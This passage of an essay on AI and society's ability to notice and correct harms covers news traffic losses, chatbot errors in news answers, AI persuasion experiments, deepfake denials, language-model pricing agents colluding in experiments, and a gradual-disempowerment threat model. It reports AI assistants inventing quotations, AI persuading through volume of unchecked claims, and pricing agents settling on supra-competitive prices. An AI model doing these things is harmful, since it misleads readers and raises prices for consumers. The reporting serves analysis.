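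Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is the best-documented measurement of this effect. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults, with their consent, throughout March 2025. In April it reran their 68,879 Google searches and found that 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary but in 8% of visits to pages with one, and they clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1%. They stopped browsing altogether after 16% of visits to pages without a summary and 26% of visits to pages with one.

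Pew did not assign summaries at random, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them for 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a full question may want a single fact, and might have found it in the ordinary results without clicking. News sites made up only 5% of the sources in both the summaries and the ordinary results, so the study is mostly about other kinds of sites.

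University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that news sites' visits from Google search fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, fell by 21%. The analytics company Chartbeat supplied the data, which cover more than 2,500 sites, to the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. In the United States, search traffic fell by 38%, according to Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*.

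AI summaries probably did not cause all of this decline. In Pew's data, people clicked on a link in 15% of visits without a summary and 9% of visits with one, a difference of 40%. Summaries appeared on 18% of searches, so even if they caused the whole difference, they would have reduced total clicks by only about 7%. To cut clicks by a third, they would have had to appear on more than 80% of searches. Google may have shown them more often by the end of the year, and news searches may differ from others, but 18% is far below 80%. Measuring from November 2024 also exaggerates the decline, because Americans elected a president that month and read far more news than usual. Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge* quotes Nic Newman, who wrote the Reuters Institute's report, as saying it is unclear how much of the fall is due to AI Overviews.

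News organisations had lost most of their old income well before AI began to affect it. American newspapers earned about $49 billion from advertising in 2005 and less than $10 billion in 2020, as advertisers moved to Google, Facebook and free listings sites. Newspapers cut more than half of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020. Audiences have continued to move away since, many of them to social media and video networks. The share of people who get news directly from news websites and apps fell from 63% in 2021 to 51% in 2026, and the share who get it from television fell from 64% to 52%, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. AI is therefore taking income from an industry that already had too little to pay for much of its former reporting, and an estimate of AI's effect should exclude the earlier losses.

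Chatbots are still a small part of the problem. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 10% of people used one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Of these users, 42% said they always or often clicked through to the sources. PPC Land's *News sites are dying* gives a much lower figure for click-throughs of 4%, compared with 19% for search results and 17% for social media. The two figures are consistent if the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, because 42% of 10% is about 4%. People may also overestimate how often they click. Either way, chatbots bring publishers few readers today, but they will matter more if they replace search.

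The losses also seem uneven. PPC Land cites Chartbeat data from March 2026 showing that small publishers had lost 60% of their search traffic. This matters for the adaptation loop because a small local paper may be the only one with a reporter near a leaking factory or a badly run hospital.

### Licences and lawsuits

Publishers have responded by suing AI companies and by licensing articles to them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and in May 2025 it agreed to license its work to Amazon. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. It argued that Google's dominance in search leaves publishers no practical way to refuse the use of their work in these summaries.

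The known licences are worth little compared with the publishers' revenue. Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, or about 1% of the paper's revenue. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth about $250 million over five years, or roughly 0.5% of its revenue each year. A local paper has far less to sell and cannot afford a long lawsuit.

Copyright is also a poor tool for this purpose, because it protects a reporter's wording but not the facts. Even a publisher that won in court might be unable to stop an AI company from restating its reporters' findings in new words. News executives told the Reuters Institute that they would concentrate on original reporting and on video platforms. That strategy would help society notice harms if it were profitable, but a chatbot can summarise an original investigation as easily as a routine story.

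### Errors in AI answers about the news

The largest test of what readers get instead is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

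They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%) and included missing sources and sources that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy errors appeared in 20% of answers, and 14% lacked necessary context. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

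Some errors were elementary. In late May, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. One of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer. Perplexity invented quotations from a trade union and a city council about a strike. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of all questions, so readers had little warning when an answer was a guess.

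The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), describes the 45% as misrepresentation. That is too strong, since an accurate answer with a missing source could count towards the figure. The 20% for accuracy better measures how often an answer was materially wrong. The broadcasters were also judging how rival products used their own work, and they did not rate answers that people found by ordinary search or wrote themselves. The study therefore shows that the assistants made many errors, but not that their users are worse informed than they would otherwise be.

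The assistants made errors most often when the facts were incomplete and changing, because they combined articles from different dates. Excluding problems with sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The facts about a new harm are also usually incomplete and changing, and this is the news that matters most to adaptation.

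The assistants had improved, though. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds of testing, about six months apart. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the full study in 2026. It was still citing the 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

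Other groups have tested newer models, with different questions and standards. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the results as mixed, with many reliable answers but some out-of-date ones presented as current. A report by the Turkish news service TRT Haber, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, says that one of the five, DeepSeek, named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

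Forum AI, a start-up, reported a harsher result in May. It put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found factual errors in nearly 36% of their answers about elections (The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*). Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so its figure deserves less weight than those from human reviewers.

In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several chatbots accepted AI-made images as real. Some later corrected themselves, often citing the article Full Fact had since published. AI answers about new events depend on someone else checking the facts, so if publishers' income fell, the answers would eventually get worse too.

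Errors in AI summaries can also reduce trust in the original publisher. In BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. If a chatbot misquotes one story, a reporter may then find it harder to convince readers of a harm in a later one.

### AI against expert persuaders

Whether people agree on a cause also depends on who argues best. A company whose product may have injured people will dispute the evidence, and it could use AI to argue its case at length with every person who asks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI persuades people. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

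In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research.

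| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

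The likely reason is that the AI made more factual claims, about 37 in a conversation compared with 12 when restricted. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when claims were false, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to how strongly they felt that the AI had made things up. In a dispute about what caused a harm, a side could therefore persuade more people by making many claims, whether or not they are true.

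The fourth experiment tested behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

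We can learn little from the experiments about how many votes AI could change. The participants were paid survey volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for a quarter of an hour, which few voters would do for a campaign. They discussed policies and heard only one side in each conversation. In an election, both sides can use AI, and people also talk to friends and relatives they trust. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers measure how much a message moves each person but neglect how many people it reaches.

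If a campaign held such conversations with 3% of voters, and the effect had faded to 1.9 points by polling day, average agreement across the electorate would rise by about 0.06 points. If the conversations took place the night before, it would rise by about 0.4 points, which might matter in a very close vote. But the companies that run popular chatbots already have the reach that a campaign lacks. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these companies could influence contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists against richer opponents.

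### True evidence that people dismiss as fake

A society can also fail to agree on a cause because the guilty party denies the evidence. Convincing fakes make this easier, because people can claim that a genuine recording is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". The tactic has already appeared in court, where it is known as the "deepfake defense". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses its use in international criminal trials, where a commander filmed giving an unlawful order might say that someone had cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges don't believe it, because someone has to spend time and money disproving it.

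In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured how well such denials work. In five survey experiments, they presented over 15,000 American adults with real scandals involving politicians, then showed some participants a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. According to EGAP's summary, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, the false denial protected the politician's support better than silence or an apology when participants had read about the scandal, even among voters of other parties. The denial mostly failed when participants had seen a video of the scandal.

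The result for video is reassuring but may be out of date. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out that it relies on people readily believing what they see, and the experiments predate the best video generators. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones. During the 2026 war with Iran, people mistook a real video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu for a fake.

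The result for text is more worrying for journalism because most investigations of companies and agencies rest on documents, interviews and unnamed sources, which readers see only through the reporter's account. This kind of evidence was already easier to deny, and denying it does not require a deepfake.

A case from Sudan gives some evidence from outside the laboratory. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol responded to an embarrassing recording by saying it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice. Investigators established that the recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes (2026)* finds that the public trusted Ardol's statement even less than it trusted a real deepfake, but was also more uncertain about the statement. People had many reasons to distrust a politician, so their distrust does not mean they believed the recording, and their uncertainty may have been enough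 for his purposes.

Reporters can respond by showing more of their evidence, such as the original file, the filming location and a second witness. This makes each story slower and more expensive to produce, while publishers have less money. Asking a chatbot is not yet a good substitute, because chatbots often accepted AI-made images as real in Full Fact's trial.

### What reporters gain from AI

AI also makes some investigations faster. The Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies that journalists published in 2016, contained 11.5 million documents. At a minute each, one person would need about 95 working years to read them. The reporters relied on search software, which finds the words they think to type. A language model can also search by meaning. For example, it can look for emails in which a manager seems to know about a fault, even if nobody used the word "fault". It may still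 miss the most important document, as in the childcare file example, but a reporter who finds one good document can check it and does not need a complete set.

Large newsrooms have adopted such tools cautiously. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares three of them. Reuters uses AI to speed up financial news, and the BBC uses it for summaries, editing and translation. The Guardian limits it to supporting work, including transcription and document analysis. All three require people to check or oversee the results. The comparison is based on public policies, trial reports and presentations, so it shows what the newsrooms intend, but not how many more harms the tools have helped their reporters find.

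Publishers need not spend the savings on investigations either. A publisher that is losing income may use AI to produce the same news with fewer reporters. During a strike at the Guardian in December 2024, managers allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines, though the company disputes the details. AI would help journalists notice more harms only if publishers used at least some of the time saved to look for them.

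### Whether AI's own harms go unreported

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 received enormous coverage because they were sudden events with a known victim and an obvious story. The press is more likely to miss a harm when the victim does not know that software was involved. A mother who loses a benefit because a ranking system put her employer's letter fourteenth, for example, has no reason to call a reporter. The coverage of the break-ins is therefore almost no guide to how often harms like hers occur.

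Publishers also have their own disputes with AI companies, over lost traffic and the unlicensed use of articles. These are real harms, and journalists are unusually well placed to notice them, but no similar group is likely to notice when an automated system refuses someone insurance.

Counts of reported incidents are inconclusive. According to Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development figures cited by Advanced Television, reports of AI incidents involving child safety doubled between 2022 and 2025. The increase could reflect more harm, wider use of AI by children or closer attention from reporters. Counts from the AI Incident Database are ambiguous in the same way.

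A better test would compare press reports with an independent source. Suppose that reporters uncover 40 wrongful AI decisions at an agency in one year. Auditors then examine a random sample of the agency's files and find 50 wrongful decisions, 10 of which the press had already reported. Reporters had found a fifth of the cases in the sample, which suggests that their 40 were about a fifth of a total of roughly 200. If reporters and auditors both tended to notice the more conspicuous cases, the true number would be higher. Such audits need access to files that agencies and companies seldom open voluntarily, and reporters often have to expose a few cases before anyone orders an audit.

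## Markets, taxes and bargaining power

Markets can react to some problems before any reporter or auditor investigates them. If a shop charges too much, its customers go to a rival. Markets therefore help detect and correct problems in the adaptation loop, and regulators step in when competition fails, for instance when sellers secretly agree to keep prices high.

AI affects markets directly, because companies now let software set prices and trade shares. It may also, more slowly, change the value of people's work and therefore how much governments need their citizens.

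### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each earns $10,000 a week. A station that undercuts the other earns $18,000 in the first week, but then its rival cuts prices too, and each earns $6,000 a week from then on.

An owner who cares only about this week will undercut. But if the owner values a dollar next week at 95 cents today, keeping the high price is worth 10,000 / (1 − 0.95), or $200,000, while undercutting is worth 18,000 + 0.95 × 6,000 / (1 − 0.95), or $132,000. Both stations do better at the high price, and the owners don't have to speak to each other to keep it there.

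A pricing program can learn by trial and error to avoid price cuts, because it earns less whenever a cut makes its rival retaliate. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), researchers began to worry around 2015 that pricing programs would learn to charge more than the competitive price. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that this could happen in simulations with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that Fish and colleagues then asked whether language models would do the same without being told to collude.

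*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes a recent experiment of this kind. Two language models acted as rival sellers and set prices repeatedly, with future income discounted at the same rate as in the petrol example. The competitive price was about $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92. In all ten runs, prices settled at about $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price and 6% below the monopoly price. This took 195 rounds on average. The models' written reasoning often mentioned stability and avoiding a price war, although such text is not a reliable record of how a model reaches its output.

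Ten runs with two sellers differ greatly from a real market, where there may be many sellers and new ones can enter. The effect also depended on the software. In trials that involved Q-learning, prices never settled and ended only 2% or 8% above the competitive level.

However, the high prices do not seem to depend on the sellers' starting prices. In an experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (August 2026), the sellers began within five cents of the competitive price, played 300 rounds and still colluded. Random noise, if it had any effect, made the collusion worse. The experiment used a small, freely available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so a seller would not need an advanced system to get this result.

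Some evidence also comes from real markets. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites several studies that link pricing algorithms to higher prices, including one of American rental housing. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose when both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. One would expect this result if the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other.

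Competition law is poorly suited to this. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts have held that similar prices alone do not prove a conspiracy. Investigators therefore look for meetings, messages or shared data. They found shared data at RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords based partly on their private records, and the Justice Department sued the company in 2024. But the sellers in the experiments shared no such data and saw only each other's prices, which any shopper can see.

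Legislatures could change the legal test, but they would have to decide what to forbid. A ban on matching a rival's price would penalise ordinary competition, and a ban on high prices could penalise sellers whose costs are high. The August paper proposes certification, which would avoid some of these difficulties. A regulator could run a pricing program against copies of itself in a simulated market and refuse approval if prices rose far above the competitive level. The regulator would need staff who could run such tests, and sellers might tune their programs to pass them.

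### Trading software and the Flash Crash

Traders can do something similar with information. Suppose a share costs $100, and two traders learn that it is really worth $110. Every 100 shares they buy between them raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises to $106.67, and each makes about $1,111. If each buys only 250, the price stops at $105, and each makes $1,250. The traders earn more than they would by competing, but the share price reflects the company's value less accurately.

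Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested this in 2025 with simulated traders that learned by trial and error. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the programs learned to under-react to information and made more profit than competition would have allowed, without any agreement or communication. Sometimes this was because each program would punish a rival that traded too aggressively, which happened only when prices were not already very accurate and the informed traders' advantage was not too great. In other cases the programs shared the same learning bias, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". That form of collusion persisted even in efficient markets, and a regulator would find it harder still to prosecute because no trader is threatening another.

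According to the survey, a market can produce accurate prices even if individual traders are foolish, as long as their mistakes are independent and cancel out. But traders that run the same model may all make the same mistake.

Optimists can reply that markets have dealt with disruptive software before. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, a fund used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date). The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close, and regained most of the loss within half an hour. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile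 Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds.

Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading for five minutes if a price moved by 10% within five minutes. From 2013 a system of price bands gradually replaced them. It blocked trades at prices too far from a share's recent average, and paused trading if the price stayed at the limit. On 24 August 2015 the new system triggered almost 1,300 halts, which made it harder to price the funds that held many of the affected shares. Exchanges then revised the procedure for restarting trading. The adaptation loop worked well in this case, because regulators acted quickly and exchanges corrected a flaw in the new system.

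But the crash was easier to respond to than other harms may be. Everyone could see it within minutes, and the people who lost money were mostly investors with lawyers and access to regulators. The remedy also worked without agreement on the cause, which mattered because prosecutors took five years to charge a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. If every trading program instead under-reacted a little, there would be no crash to investigate, and prices would never move fast enough to trip a circuit breaker.

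The Flash Crash is therefore good evidence that regulators can contain sudden failures of trading software, which AI trading may well make more common. It offers little evidence about whether they can contain collusion that develops slowly, and none about what happens if technology changes the standing of the people regulators act for.

### The argument from gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of that argument. They begin by observing that the economy, culture and the state serve people's interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need their work and thought to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate influence,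 but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

In the economy, the dependence works through wages. Consumer spending equals about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to pay workers. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. If AI did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, workers would have far fewer tasks to move to.

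The state also needs people to pay taxes, staff the administration and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force might not refuse, so a government could ignore public anger at less risk. AI surveillance might also help it stop protests before they grew.

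Kulveit and colleagues use the "rentier state", which lives on income from oil or another resource, as an example of a state that needs its citizens less. Such a state can do without most taxes and use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. People who pay little tax also tend to take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lived on taxes from AI companies to develop in a similar way.

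The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have spread through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers.

Nobody has to plan the shift from human work to AI. Companies hand work to AI because their competitors do, because software can be copied while an expert takes years to train, and because they pay no payroll tax on software. Young people stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely. Governments turn to AI because they face rival states and pressure to cut costs, and because AI systems do not form factions or challenge their superiors as officials do.

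Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and culture can do harm as easily as it can correct problems. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes for decades. Even a well-meant correction can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI destroys most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

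In the paper's milder outcome, people become richer but lose their say over what the economy produces and what the state does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They suggest measuring AI's share of national output separately from those of labour and capital, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mainly as stopgaps, because costlier limits create stronger incentives to evade them.

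Some of these claims are much more plausible than others. It is well established that rulers pay attention to people they need, but people would permanently lose influence only if AI did nearly all important work, including policing, and every attempt at correction failed. Even a partial loss of bargaining power would affect adaptation, because people would find it harder to make institutions deal with the harms they complain about. In the gap model, this would reduce the share of the gap closed each year.

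### How much the US government depends on work

Federal revenue gives a rough measure of one part of this dependence. The US government collected $5.403 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to a tracker by Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Individual income taxes supplied 52.7% of this and payroll taxes 33.5%, about 86% together.

That figure overstates taxes on labour, because people also pay income tax on dividends and other investment income. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), from the research institute RAND, gives 84%, which matches the two taxes' total in the U.S. Treasury figures for fiscal 2025. Brookings, using 2023 data, puts labour's contribution at about three quarters. *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*, by the newsletter writer viewfromthepeak, uses a narrower count of only payroll tax and the income tax that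 employers withhold, which comes to about $3.54 trillion for fiscal 2025, or 68% of receipts.

If taxes on labour supply three quarters of government revenue, which is a reasonable estimate, they raised about $4.05 trillion in fiscal 2026. If AI shifted a fifth of labour income to the owners of companies and machines, and taxes on labour fell in proportion, they would raise $810 billion less. The government would lose 15% of its revenue if it raised nothing from the new profits. In practice it would tax them, though probably at a lower rate than labour income.

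If the government replaced every lost dollar by taxing AI profits, the budget would stay the same size, but labour would supply 60% of it instead of 75%. Even a very large shift in income would therefore leave the government dependent on workers for most of its money. Revenue from taxes on labour would have to fall by more than half before it made up only a third of the budget.

The two cases show why a fiscal problem differs from a loss of bargaining power. A government that successfully taxes AI has solved the fiscal problem, but it needs its workers less than before, so they have less bargaining power. The usual advice on taxing AI deals mainly with the fiscal problem.

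In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out tax policy for an economy in which AI gradually replaces labour. In their model, capital receives a share *α* of output and wages make up the remaining 1 − *α*, so a tax at rate *τ* on wages raises *τ*(1 − *α*) of output. With *α* = 0.4 and a tax of 30%, the government collects 18% of output. If *α* rises to 0.9, the same tax collects 3%, and even a 100% tax on wages could collect at most 10%.

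Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. Later, AI systems might use most resources for purposes other than human consumption, in which case governments would have to tax the AI capital itself. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. People would let too much capital accumulate for later if the tax were lower, and would consume too much too soon if it were higher.

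If most people live on government payments, a consumption tax only returns some of the government's own money, so it may not keep the government dependent on its citizens. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss public investment funds and broad ownership of AI companies, which might preserve more bargaining power, since shareholders have legal claims of their own. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough, citing the English landowners who lost power to industrialists despite starting out much richer.

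Income tax and national insurance made up just 42% of British government revenue in 2024–25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Yet British voters do not seem to have only half the influence of American voters. The comparison is imperfect, because the American figure leaves out state taxes and the British pay more tax on what they buy, but it suggests that a government's tax mix is a poor guide to how well it serves the public.

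### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that the displacement has not happened. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base would shrink only if labour's share of income fell dramatically and stayed low for years. ITIF considers that unlikely because workers who lose jobs to AI will probably find others.

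Tax receipts to late 2026 support this. In the first ten months of fiscal 2026, income tax receipts rose by 7% and payroll taxes by 3% from a year earlier, which the American Action Forum (2026) attributes to higher wages and salaries. Corporate tax receipts fell by 24% over the same period because of new deductions for business investment. The government became more dependent on taxes from individuals while companies were spending heavily on AI, although a tax law caused this shift. In October, individual income tax receipts were 14% lower than a year before, but payroll taxes were 3% higher, and that rise is hard to reconcile with a sudden loss of jobs.

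Total receipts cannot show whether particular groups, such as young programmers, are losing work while others earn more. They also provide no evidence about the AI systems of 2030. Kulveit and colleagues argued about what would happen if AI replaced most labour, and current data can only show that it has not yet done so.

Another reply is that people keep their votes and legal rights even when nobody needs their work. Retired people are the clearest example. The US government spends a great deal on their pensions and healthcare, yet politicians are notoriously afraid to cut these benefits because retired people vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but expect them to have less influence on policy as AI systems take over drafting it and carrying it out.

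The example of pensioners is only partly reassuring. Younger voters have reasons to defend pensions, since they have parents and will grow old themselves. If most people had no economic value, they would have no such allies, although they would hold most of the votes.

Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse to work, and whether they can refuse depends on law, force and organisation. Slave owners in the American South depended completely on the labour of enslaved people, who had almost no rights. After emancipation, planters still needed Black workers, but Southern states took the vote from most Black men. These cases weaken the claim that economic need has kept institutions in line with people's interests. They also make the protection of legal rights more important, whatever happens to jobs.

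Resource-rich democracies also challenge the comparison with rentier states. Norway has stayed democratic despite enormous oil income, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes its people heavily and puts most of the oil money in a savings fund. Botswana is a stronger counterexample. It was very poor at independence in 1966 and soon came to rely on diamonds for much of its revenue, but it has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 the party that had always governed lost and gave up power peacefully.

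Political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth obstructs democracy. Michael Ross found that it tends to, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. At most, one can say that resource income does not determine the outcome and probably does less harm where strong institutions came first, which is a point in favour of today's democracies. But even an oil state has to hire people for its police and army, so no rentier state is a full model of a government that could automate that work too.

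*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming, often without argument, that technology will keep advancing while human influence declines. Progress in AI itself depends on working power grids, enforceable contracts and chip factories with suppliers in many countries. If institutions deteriorated badly, progress might slow before AI could replace the people who keep those institutions running. The decline would still do harm, but there might be time to reverse it.

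### Governments and their AI suppliers

Long before AI replaces most workers, governments may come to depend on the few companies that build the best models. Schmitz and Bryson warned that an agency with a single supplier is open to blackmail. But in the main dispute of this kind so far, the government pressured the supplier.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, won its first direct contract with the Pentagon in 2025. In later negotiations over a military AI platform, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed, except for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved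 for foreign adversaries (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes the background). The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

The courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under one statute was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism and given it no chance to respond. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

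The evidence in the second case included an agency's complaint that Claude had refused to answer its researchers' questions. The Pentagon said soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court thought this concern reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

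The dispute is relevant to gradual disempowerment because officials and soldiers have sometimes protected the public by refusing an order. Anthropic tried to build two such refusals into its contract. Under the appeals court's reasoning, the ability to make a model refuse can count as a security risk, whatever the reason for the refusal, so a company that wants military work has a strong incentive to give up that ability. The Pentagon's position also has some merit, since voters did not choose Anthropic to decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. But a legislature could have passed a law governing the two uses. Because none did, a private company and a government department were left to negotiate over surveillance of the public.

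The government's dependence on Anthropic is harder to judge. When Hegseth announced the ban, he said Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months to allow a transition. Judge Lin's court also noted that the government had kept working closely with the company after calling it a threat, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. Replacing a supplier evidently takes time, even when a government wants to do it immediately. But Anthropic has competitors, and a government that can switch within months does not depend heavily on any one supplier.

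### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who writes the rules, as railways and utilities did before them. In the American elections of November 2026, two networks of political groups spent most of the money devoted specifically to AI. One, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules. Half of the $80 million its fundraising arm had raised before the election came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

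| Group | Aim | Spending | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter AI regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
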